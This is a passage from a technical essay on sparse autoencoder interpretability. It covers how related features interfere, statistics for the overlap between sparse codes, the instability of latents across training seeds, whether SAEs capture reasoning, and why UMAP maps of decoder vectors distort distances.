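The word "Beatles" depended even more on its context. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only active word, and in 81% of the test samples that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. A researcher who activated only this feature would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent it.

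Prieto and colleagues also found that, at d = 800 and with a threshold of 0.5 on their accuracy measure, a purely linear reader could restore the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear reader. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold. Some of the 522 words may not benefit from helpful interference. Very frequent words may have directions almost perpendicular to the rest, and a linear reader could restore those too.

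The angles between related words also depended on the number of dimensions, d. At d = 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened as d rose to 800 and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The directions for the months likewise became nearly perpendicular in larger networks, although the months were as closely related as before. A high cosine between two feature directions can therefore be evidence that the features occur together, but a cosine near zero is only weak evidence that they don't.

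Correlations also change the estimate of typical interference, because the contributions no longer cancel. If 64 active features each have a cosine of 0.02 with the direction of an absent feature, and all the signs agree, the reading for the absent feature is 1.28, about ten times the 0.125 expected for random directions. Yet 0.02 is an ordinary cosine between random vectors at d = 4,096. A text about 1960s pop music could produce such a reading for an absent "Beatles" feature. In such cases, a network needs a larger negative constant or directions that keep these features apart.

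### Interference that actually occurs

The overlap between two features matters only when both are active. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore measures interference as the product of three numbers: the cosine between the two feature directions, the share of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If all strengths are 1, two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are both active on one in 10,000 inputs score 0.00005. Two features with a cosine of 0.05 that are both active on a tenth of inputs score 0.005, a hundred times as much.

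They applied this to SAEs trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 40 active at once. In SAEs that used the same vectors for encoder and decoder, the total overlap between feature directions rose during training, while the actual interference fell from an early peak. A researcher who looked only at the cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse. Training mainly separated the latents that were often active together.

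When the encoder had its own vectors, latents that were often and strongly active together tended to have decoder vectors with positive cosines, but the dot products between one such latent's encoder vector and another's decoder vector stayed close to zero. Garg and colleagues derived this condition for accurate reading, so at least in SAEs, training separates feature directions from probe directions.

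The positive overlaps were substantial. In these SAEs, the positive and negative contributions from pairs of latents together amounted to 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstructed activation. Costa and Tolooshams caution that positive contributions do not by themselves mean a better reconstruction.

The angles also depended on the SAE's design. When the encoder and decoder shared vectors, the latents that were most active together were close to perpendicular, but with separate encoder vectors, the angles between them could be smaller. Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same model's activations, so the difference cannot come from the language model.

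## Comparing the sparse codes of two inputs

Researchers can compare two inputs by running both through the same SAE and counting the latents active for both. This count, called the overlap, means little unless we know how large it would be for two unrelated inputs.

Suppose an SAE has m = 16,384 latents, of which exactly k = 64 are active for every input. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every active latent has the value 1.

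### Overlap between random codes

There are about 4 × 10^180 ways to choose 64 latents out of 16,384. If two inputs each activate 64 latents at random, each latent in the second code has a 64/16,384 = 1/256 chance of also being in the first, so the two codes share 64/256 = 0.25 latents on average.

The chance that they share exactly b latents is

C(64, b) × C(16,320, 64 − b) / C(16,384, 64),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of n. The first factor counts the ways to pick b latents from the first code, and the second counts the ways to pick the rest from the 16,320 latents outside it. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015), a paper on brain-inspired codes, uses this formula to calculate how often a random code would pass for a noisy copy of a given one.

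In the example, 78% of random pairs share no latent, 20% share one and 2.4% share two. About 5 pairs in a million share five or more. (The figure is 7 in a million if every latent fires independently with chance 1/256, so that the number of active latents varies a little.) An overlap of five is therefore strong evidence that two inputs are related. Codes can also be recognized after a lot of noise. If half of a code's latents changed at random, it would still share about 32 with the original, and the chance of an unrelated code sharing that many is about 10^−63.

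### Distance, cosine, overlap and Jaccard similarity

The squared Euclidean distance between two codes of zeros and ones is the number of latents on which they differ, which is 2 × (64 − b). Codes that share no latents are √128 ≈ 11.3 apart, and codes that share five are √118 ≈ 10.9 apart. An overlap of five latents, which would arise by chance five times in a million, thus lowers the distance by only 4%.

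The dot product of two such codes is their overlap, b (*How Can We Be So Dense?*, 2019), so the cosine is b/64. Jaccard similarity is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one, or b/(128 − b).

| Shared latents | Distance | Cosine | Jaccard | Chance of at least this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 11.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 22% |
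| 5 | 10.9 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 5 in a million |
| 16 | 9.8 | 0.25 | 0.14 | about 10^−25 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | about 10^−63 |

All four measures depend only on b here, so they rank candidates identically, but some are easier to misjudge than others. A cosine of 0.08 is more than nine standard deviations above the average for random codes, even though it looks negligible. This narrow spread among random codes is distance concentration in a sparse setting. Among a million random codes, the nearest one to a query typically shares about five latents with it and the farthest share none, which gives a relative contrast of 0.04.

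The measures disagree when the number of active latents varies, as it does in many SAEs. Suppose the query has 64 active latents, one candidate has 200 and shares 32 of them with the query, and another has 16 and shares none. The Euclidean distances are √200 ≈ 14.1 and √80 ≈ 8.9, so the candidate that shares no latents is nearer. Like short activation vectors, short codes have an advantage in distance searches and can become hubs as a result. Raw overlap favors codes with more active latents, because they share more latents with every other code. By chance, a code with 200 active latents shares 0.78 latents with the query on average, and one with 16 shares 0.06.

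Cosine and Jaccard similarity both correct for code size, but Jaccard similarity more heavily penalizes a code that covers only a small part of the query. A code consisting of only 16 of the query's 64 latents has a cosine of 0.5 with the query and a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. A code with 64 active latents that shares 32 with the query also has a cosine of 0.5, but its Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

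Real latents also have strengths, which overlap and Jaccard similarity ignore. If one latent has strength 10 in both codes, and each code has 63 others of strength 1 that the other code lacks, the cosine similarity is 100/163 ≈ 0.61 while the Jaccard similarity is 0.008. The codes share only the strongest latent in each, so it isn't obvious which measure describes their similarity better.

### Unequal firing rates

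Random choice is a poor model of real codes because some latents fire far more often than others. If latent i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, two unrelated inputs both activate it with probability pᵢ², so the average overlap is

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ².

If every latent has the same activation rate of 1/256, this sum is 16,384/256² = 0.25. The sum is larger if the rates are unequal but 64 latents are still active on average.

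In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data for SAEs, firing rates follow Zipf's law by default, as word frequencies do, so the i-th most common feature has a rate roughly proportional to 1/i. If we apply this to the example and cap each latent's rate at 1/2, the rates are about 8.1/i from the 17th latent on. Two unrelated inputs then share 8 latents on average instead of 0.25, and the 16 most frequent latents account for half of that. An overlap of five is therefore no longer overwhelming evidence that two inputs are related, since unrelated inputs share more than that on average.

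Some latents in published SAEs fire very often. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared three kinds of SAE with 32 active latents. The median latent fired on between 0.24% and 1.10% of tokens, but some fired on more than 10%. In the image SAEs of *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), between 0.25% and 1.83% of the latents in use were active in more than half of the images. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 0.25% would be 41 latents, and two unrelated images would share at least ten of them on average.

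Such frequent latents seem to reflect something in the activations rather than a fault of training, which is a reason not to simply delete them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They took the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, removed their directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any frequent latents. Removing the directions of equally many rare latents had no such effect.

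Some latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model is about the next token. Two unrelated tokens may share a position latent because both come late in a sentence, which is a real similarity but seldom the one a researcher is looking for.

When latents fire together, large overlaps become more common, though the formula for the average overlap still holds. Suppose the 16,384 latents form 4,096 groups of four, and the members of a group always fire together. Two random codes still share 0.25 latents on average, but the number they share is now always a multiple of four. The chance of sharing five or more rises from 5 in a million to about 1 in 600.

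Real latents overlap less completely than this. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the latents of image SAEs in a tree and compared each latent with the others on its branch. In an SAE for the image model CLIP, about 1,700 latents shared a branch with a latent that fired alongside them in more than half of the cases where either fired. In an SAE for DINO, another image model, about 700 did.

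A researcher can avoid modelling any of this by measuring how much the sparse codes overlap in a few thousand pairs of unrelated inputs, using the same SAE and the same kind of text.

### Weighting latents by rarity

Search engines face the same problem with words, because sharing the word "the" does not make two documents related. BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, gives each word a weight of roughly log((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of documents that contain it. The same formula gives a latent a weight of 0 if it fires on half of the inputs, 2.2 if it fires on a tenth, and 5.5 if it fires on 1 in 256.

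Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, built a search engine from sparse codes. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on models that turn texts into vectors for search. They used no search data to train the SAEs. For each document, they added up the codes of all tokens, took the square root of each entry and treated the results as word counts for BM25. They report that this did better than ranking by cosine on both tested models that normally use one vector per document. They also found that the latents' firing rates roughly follow Zipf's law, the kind of distribution BM25 was designed for.

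This is good evidence that overlap between sparse codes can measure relatedness, though three of the four authors work for Mixedbread, a company that sells search technology. It is weaker evidence that sparse codes are better than dense vectors, because some of the improvement may come from keeping more information. The ordinary method compresses a whole document into one vector, while the SAE encodes every token separately and can keep hundreds of latents per document.

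### How much related inputs share

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how the code of a phrase changes when the text around it changes. They used 27 published SAEs for eight language models and 1,000 short prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They altered each prompt in six ways and compared the codes at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same. The table converts their average Jaccard similarities into the number of latents two codes would share if each had 64 active.

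| Change to the prompt | Jaccard | Equivalent overlap out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Another word swapped, such as "Olivia" for "Maya" | 0.78 | 56 |
| Punctuation added | 0.69 | 52 |
| An instruction such as "Restate and answer" in front | 0.39 | 36 |
| An irrelevant sentence in front | 0.38 | 35 |
| A label such as "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 | 35 |
| A distracting task in front | 0.36 | 34 |

Putting an unrelated sentence in front of the prompt thus replaces nearly half of the active latents, even though the phrase and its meaning stay the same. The overlap of 35 is still far above the 0.25 for random codes and the 8 in the Zipf example.

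The replaced latents change in an at least partly predictable way. For each prompt, Mei and Ma selected up to 20 latents that changed strongly and mostly in the same direction. In new variants of the same kind, these latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from those that changed strongly. In the Pythia models, most of the change from added sentences disappeared when Mei and Ma stopped the model from attending to those sentences. The code describes the phrase in its context, so a lower overlap can correctly reflect a difference between contexts.

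Overlap can also miss a real similarity. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) argues that an SAE may assign many latents to different parts of one common feature. Two similar inputs may then activate neighbouring latents instead of the same one.

### Averages of sparse codes

Researchers often summarise a group of vectors by its average, but the average of a group of sparse codes is usually not a possible code, because the set of possible codes is not convex.

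If the strengths can vary again, the codes that use the same 64 latents fill a flat, 64-dimensional piece of the code space, bounded where a strength reaches zero. Each choice of 64 latents gives another such piece, so there are about 4 × 10^180 of them, and all of them contain the origin. An SAE with three latents and k = 2 has three pieces, arranged like the floor and two walls that meet at the corner of a room, with the origin at the corner.

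Two pieces meet only where all the latents they don't share are zero. If they share b latents, they meet in a piece with b dimensions. Most random pairs (78%) share no latents, so they meet only at the origin.

In the toy layer, the French contract had the code (2, 3, 0, 0). A question about a city might have the code (0, 0, 2, 1). Their average, (1, 1.5, 1, 0.5), has four active latents, while each text has only two. It represents a text that is faintly French, legal, a question and about a city, which describes neither text. With k = 64, the average of two codes that share no active latents has 128 active latents, each at half its original value. The codes of the same phrase with and without an irrelevant sentence share 35 active latents, but their average still has 93.

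The straight line between two codes with different active sets therefore lies outside the set of 64-sparse codes everywhere except at its ends. In the example with values of zero and one, two codes that share no active latents are 11.3 apart in a straight line. A path that stays within the set can go straight from the first code to the point where all latents are zero, and then straight to the second code, for a total length of 8 + 8 = 16.

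Averaging more codes makes the mismatch worse. The average of 100 random codes has about 5,300 non-zero entries, most of them equal to 0.01. A clustering method that represents each group by its average therefore uses centres that no input could produce. The average is still useful as a list of firing rates, because each entry is the share of the group on which that latent was active. Researchers often compare these rates between two groups of texts to see which latents fire more often in one of them, which helps them decide what a latent represents.

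### What a sparsity penalty suppresses

That use of the comparison assumes that the SAE keeps the property that separates the groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the SAE may keep only a side effect of that property. For example, texts in which a model reasons step by step contain many different arguments but tend to share certain words, such as "wait", and the SAE may keep only those words.

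Their mathematical model describes the activation on a reasoning text as a cue of strength a along one fixed direction, plus a remainder for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. The remainder has an average squared length of b², spread evenly over r other directions. Its strength along each of them is Gaussian with standard deviation b/√r. The SAE's feature directions are these r + 1 directions, all perpendicular, so without a sparsity penalty the code could reproduce the activation perfectly.

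1. The code minimises the squared error plus λ times the total of the absolute strengths. Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be chosen separately.
2. For a true strength x, the best choice is to move x towards zero by λ/2, or to set it to zero if it is smaller than that.
3. The cue therefore keeps the strength a − λ/2, however large r is.
4. The strengths in the remainder have a typical size of b/√r, which falls below λ/2 as r grows. The average squared length that survives is at most b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√r/(2b) and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For a fixed penalty, this bound falls exponentially with r.

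When a = b = 1, the cue and the remainder contribute equally to the activation. With λ = 0.5, the cue always keeps a strength of 0.75. The remainder keeps 42% of its squared length if it spreads over 4 directions, 15% if it spreads over 16 and 0.24% if it spreads over 100.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. With k = 64 and r = 4,096, the code retains about 12% of the remainder's squared length. A cue would appear in the code even if it were only about 4% as long as the remainder.

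The theorem depends heavily on how it models reasoning. No sparse code can describe the remainder well if it has no preferred directions, but an SAE could represent reasoning that combined a few features at a time. The model also leaves out training, during which an SAE could learn latents for common patterns in the remainder. Ma and colleagues call their analysis motivational and rely on experiments to test whether the problem occurs.

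They ran these experiments in 22 configurations of model, layer and data set. In each, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the latents responded. The 90% figure includes weak responses. They scored each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting the words, which makes weak responses easier to find. In the 14 main configurations, 23% to 66% of the latents responded strongly.

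For latents that did not respond, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, was asked to find counterexamples. It had to write texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and to rephrase reasoning texts so that they no longer activated it. All 248 latents tested this way failed. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on the formal style of textbook explanations.

A search for counterexamples with up to ten attempts is a hard test, and it would help to know how many latents with uncontroversial meanings pass it. The word insertions are better evidence because they show directly that a few words are enough. The team also strengthened three of the latents while Gemma 3 12B answered test questions. This never improved accuracy, and in one case it lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%.

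SAEs may still keep the information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that it could be spread over many latents, none of which tracks reasoning by itself. But two texts can share latents because they use the same stock phrases, and may share few if they make the same argument in different words.

### SAEs trained with different seeds

Any overlap also depends on which latents the SAE learned. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and two seeds can produce different latents even when their training metrics are nearly identical, as they were in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024).

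Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the latents of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036, so such matches don't happen by chance. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents when they had 32,768 latents and were trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% when they had 131,000 latents and were trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so one SAE is likely to miss features that another would find.

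Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each the same size as the worked example (m = 16,384 and k = 64). They compared only decoder vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share to about 8% but no further.

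The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Of the 64 latents active at a typical token, about 38 are therefore stable and only 3 unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstructed activations much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a less serious problem for comparing inputs than for listing a model's features.

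SAEs trained with different seeds may also differ partly because they use different axes for the same region. The decoder vectors of unstable latents lie in a region that has fewer effective dimensions than that of stable latents and is much the same for every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 features with nearly every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane has many equally good sets of axes. The experiment shows that this mechanism is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable latent.

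Another way to match latents is by when they fire. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculated the Jaccard similarity of firing patterns across inputs. Between two SAEs with different seeds, 68% of the latents had no partner with a similarity of at least 0.1. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched the latents of two different language models, Mamba and Pythia, and found best similarities between 0.23 and 0.41. The paper acknowledges that no established baseline exists for such scores. Two unrelated latents that each fire on a share p of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.002 when p is 1/256 and 0.33 when p is 1/2. The scores could therefore be far above chance or no better than chance, depending on how often the latents fire.

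Supporters of sparse codes have a theoretical reason to expect better agreement. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that networks represent the underlying features of their data as sums of directions, and that compressed sensing can then fully recover those features, except for their order. In one of the human tests they cite, participants had to pick out the word that didn't belong from a set whose other words all scored high on the same coordinate. They succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word vectors and 71% with sparse codes of the same vectors. This supports the claim that sparse codes are easier to interpret, but people can also make sense of many of the latents that only one seed finds.

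If the theory of Klindt and colleagues applied fully to SAEs, different seeds would give the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose conclude that there is no single correct set of latents, and that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space. The alternative is that a correct set exists but SAEs are not good enough at finding it.

Choi, Lim and colleagues found support for the alternative in *Beyond SAEs* (2026). They generated artificial activations with d = 768 from known features, 60 of them active at a time. With 3,072 equally frequent features, a TopK SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18, hardly better than the best match among that many random directions, which is about 0.14. Recovery also got worse when some features were much more frequent than others, as they seem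 to be in real models.

They blame the encoder, which has to estimate the whole code in one step. Their method searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, throughout training. It recovered the features nearly perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On four real vision and language models, its results agreed better across seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE, by 17.6% for the directions and 35.9% for the strengths.

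The artificial features had random directions and were active independently of each other, which is close to the ideal case for this method. On real activations, the true features are unknown, and two runs can produce the same wrong answer. More stable latents can also come with worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable in L1 SAEs, which use a penalty like the one in Ma and colleagues' theorem. But these SAEs reproduced 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at about the same sparsity.

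## Drawing thousands of features on a flat map

An SAE with thousands of latents is too large to inspect one latent at a time, so researchers often draw the latents as points in the plane and look for groups. Bricken and colleagues published such a map of 4,608 features, 4,096 from one of their SAEs and 512 from a smaller one, both trained on the same layer of 512 neurons. The map reduces each feature's decoder vector from 512 numbers to two.

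A second map adds 16,384 features from a third SAE. The features for Arabic script form a tight group on it, and so do those for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The smallest SAE has a single base64 feature. The next has three, one responding to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting, and they take the groups on the map as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their vectors. Those vectors have 512 dimensions, so how well a flat map supports the claim depends on how the map was made.

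### How UMAP draws a map

Bricken and colleagues used UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018). This algorithm links each point to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a flat map in which linked points lie close together.

1. For each point, find the q nearest neighbours. Bricken and colleagues set q = 15 and measured distance as 1 minus the cosine.
2. Give each link a weight. If a point's nearest neighbour is at distance r, a neighbour at distance D gets the weight exp(−(D − r)/s). The algorithm chooses s separately for each point so that its q weights add up to log₂ q, which is 3.9 for q = 15.
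3. Merge the two directions of each link. If x gives y the weight a, and y gives x the weight b, the link gets a + b − ab. A point that does not list the other contributes zero.
4. Place the points in the plane, usually at starting positions computed from the links. Two points at distance t on the map have the closeness v = 1/(1 + αt^(2β)), where α and β are fixed constants. Closeness is near 1 for points that almost touch and near 0 for distant ones.
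5. Move the points to bring each closeness v nearer to the link's weight w, by reducing the sum of w·log(w/v) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) over all pairs. In practice, the algorithm picks links at random, heavier ones more often, pulls their ends together and pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points.

The second step discards most of the information about how similar the neighbours are. Suppose one feature's neighbours have cosines of 0.90, 0.89 and so on down to 0.76, and another's have cosines of 0.20, 0.19 and so on down to 0.06. Both sets get the same weights, which start at 1, 0.75 and 0.56 and end at 0.02. Making the gaps between the cosines ten times smaller would not change the weights either, because s would shrink by the same factor.

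The last step has no target distance for pairs of features without a link. The 4,608 features form 10.6 million pairs, and at most 69,120 of these have a link. If two features have a cosine of 0.3 but each narrowly misses the other's neighbour list, their pair has a weight of zero, the same as a pair at a right angle.

Small families of features cause a further problem, because UMAP gives every feature 15 neighbours even if it has only two relatives. If both relatives are equally close, each gets a weight of 1, and the 13 unrelated neighbours share the remaining 1.9, which is nearly half of the feature's total weight.

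### The area that equidistant points need

At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another. In three-dimensional space the limit is four, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and in d dimensions it is d + 1. The limit in 512 dimensions is 513, but far more unit vectors can be nearly equidistant if they are nearly orthogonal. Among 4,608 random unit vectors, the distances between pairs are about 1.41 ± 0.03, and the farthest pair is only about 1.3 times as far apart as the nearest.

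A flat drawing cannot come anywhere near this ratio, because the points need area.

1. Scale the drawing so that the closest pair is at distance 1. Discs of radius 1/2 around the points then do not overlap, and they cover a total area of 4,608 × π/4.
2. Let D be the distance between the farthest pair. No two places inside the discs are more than D + 1 apart. Of all shapes with this property, a circle of diameter D + 1 has the largest area, π(D + 1)²/4.
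3. The discs have to fit into that area, so (D + 1)² is at least 4,608 and D is at least 66.9.
4. Equal discs always leave gaps, and even the densest arrangement covers only 90.7% of the plane. Allowing for the gaps raises D to about 70.

If 4,608 features were all equally unrelated, any flat map would still draw some pairs about 70 times farther apart than others. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of points, so it would be about 150 for the second map, which has 20,992 features.

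The ratio required by the argument in the first three steps falls quickly as dimensions are added, and in ten dimensions it is only 1.3. Bricken and colleagues sorted their features into clusters using a separate ten-dimensional UMAP, so the clusters did not have to fit into the plane. The clusters still depend on the same kind of weights, which hide how similar the neighbours are.

### Measurements on maps of cells

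Biologists describe a cell by the activity of thousands of genes and routinely draw tens of thousands of cells on a flat map. Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how much such maps distort the original data in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. On average, the lists of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map and in the original space had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, which means that they shared fewer than 14 cells. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ones.

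Chari and Pachter also looked for small groups of cells that were all equally far apart in the original data. Some groups were tight and others widely spread, but both kinds looked alike on the map. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance was 4 to 200 times as high on the map, and the distortion grew with the number of cells in a group, as the area argument implies. They add that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This figure matches a standard formula for how many dimensions are enough for any data set of that size, so a particular data set may need far fewer.

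Maps can even reverse a finding. Chari and Pachter examined mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. With one method of processing the data, cells from the two conditions were well mixed in the original space but more separate on the map. With another, some populations were completely separate in the original space but looked well mixed on the map.

In their best-known experiment, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. This layout preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within them, about as well as UMAP did. They conclude that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

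Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures test only distances. They checked whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same cell type. For UMAP and t-SNE, an older method of the same kind, more than 90% did, compared with less than 62% for the elephant. However, UMAP and t-SNE recovered only 15% to 40% of the exact neighbours. Because the cell types came from clustering, they repeated the test on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

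The two sets of results are consistent, because most of a cell's neighbours on the map come from its own group but are not its true nearest neighbours. The same thing happened with the Gaussian groups earlier, where noise easily changed which point was nearest but not which group that point came from.

Lause and colleagues also make a less convincing argument. Cell types looked more compact and better separated on the maps than in the original data, and they take this as a sign that the original distances suffer from the curse of dimensionality and may not be worth preserving. But such a map would exaggerate how distinct two groups are to a reader who wants to know. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of these methods, along with lost differences in density and false paths between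 groups.

Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original space. They agree with Chari and Pachter that maps distort distances and are unsuitable for further calculations. Their defence of maps applies less well to features than to cells. A cell type can have hundreds of members, so a cell can easily have 15 neighbours of its own type, but a family of features may have only three members.

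### A control map of random directions

A map of features is easier to judge next to a map of data without structure. The simplest control is 4,608 random directions in 512 dimensions, mapped with the same settings as the real features. Each direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with its nearest neighbour and about 0.12 with its fifteenth. UMAP still links each direction to its neighbours as strongly as it would in a tight family of features, giving the nearest a weight of 1 and all 15 a combined weight of 3.9.

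McInnes and colleagues mapped points sampled uniformly from a three-dimensional cube, and with small values of q the maps showed structure that came only from random sampling. They compare this to people seeing constellations among the stars, and leave detecting such false structure to future research.

If the control map shows at most small clumps, large and clearly separate groups on the real map are evidence of real structure. The average cosine between features is a poor substitute for this comparison, because it can be low even when some features form tight groups. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Each layer's SAE also had 4,608 latents, but in 1,152 dimensions. The average absolute cosine between two decoder vectors was 0.033 to 0.040, not far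 above the 0.024 of random directions. But if random directions came in families of 16 with cosines of 0.8 to one another, the average would rise only to about 0.026.

Counting shared neighbours in the original space gives a more precise comparison than looking at two pictures. With 15 neighbours each, two linked random directions have only about 0.1 neighbours in common on average. In a family of 16 features that are all neighbours of one another, every pair has 14 in common.

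Random directions are a weak control. Real decoder vectors may have a large mean, which would inflate the cosines between them and create hubs. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the decoder vectors would be a stricter control, and an SAE trained on a language model with random weights would be stricter still. Bricken and colleagues trained such an SAE for other tests and found that many of its features responded to a single token. If its map contained the same groups as the real one, the groups would reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned.

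### Readings that can be checked

| On the map | In the original space |
|---|---|
| Two features lie side by side | Compare their cosine and shared neighbours with the control |
| Several features form a group | Check whether they list one another, and whether the group recurs across seeds and settings |
| One group is larger or looser than another | Ignore the drawn size and measure the cosines within each group |
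| A wide gap separates two groups | Ignore the gap and measure the cosines between the groups |
| A group lies at the centre or the edge | Nothing in the original space corresponds to this |

A group can recur across random seeds, values of q or software versions. UMAP picks links and points at random, so its maps differ from run to run, and redrawing the map with new seeds shows which groups are accidents of one run. Changing q is a harder test. In Chari and Pachter's cell data, different commonly used values of q moved related cell types apart or merged distinct ones. The software version can matter too because, according to the umap-learn source code, the default methods for finding neighbours and laying out points will change in a future release.

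These tests all use the same decoder vectors, so a group can pass them and still be an artefact of one SAE. Training a second SAE is a way to check for this. Bricken and colleagues trained one on another language model with the same design but a different seed, and matched features by how strongly their activations correlated across the same texts. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. A researcher could take a group from the map, find its members' matches in the second SAE and check whether they are also near neighbours there. This works even though the two models' neurons do not correspond, because the check compares directions only within each model.

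When a map's colours mark clusters, a match between the colours and the layout is weaker evidence for the clusters than it seems. Chari and Pachter point out that common software for cell data computes clusters and maps from the same neighbour links, so agreement between the two doesn't confirm the clusters. The same applies to Anthropic's map, whose clusters come from another UMAP with the same q and the same measure of distance.

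Biologists also have software for detecting distortion. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a method for finding unreliable maps and choosing better settings, and the distortions package displays distance errors on the map. In principle, researchers could apply both to decoder vectors.

### Tools for browsing features in 2026

Some researchers still draw decoder vectors directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, and compares the maps of models trained on different data. It sensibly describes the maps as exploratory and qualitative. A difference between two such maps could still come from how they were drawn, so it would need checking against each model's neighbour lists.

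Kendiukhov instead linked features that are active together more often than chance. With 32 of 4,608 features active at each position, two independent features with average firing rates would both be active at about 196 of the 4 million positions in the data. If they are both active at 392 positions, their pointwise mutual information, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the expected count, is 1. An algorithm then divided the network of links into 6 to 12 groups per layer. In the first layer, the groups corresponded to functions such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism.

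This approach finds the groups without projecting the features onto a plane, but it links features that are active together rather than features with similar directions. The base64 features for letters and digits have similar directions but would rarely be active on the same token, so the network could leave them unlinked. Grouping algorithms also tend to find groups in random networks, so a control is useful here too. The match with known biology is better evidence than the division into groups.

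In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present Concept Explorer, a tool that maps features by their descriptions instead of their directions. They asked GPT5-mini to describe 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model, based on the 16 texts that activated each feature most strongly. Another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a hierarchical version of UMAP drew them. The top level shows only landmarks, which the algorithm finds by following links between points at random and keeping the points it visits most often. Users can select a landmark and redraw the features around it.

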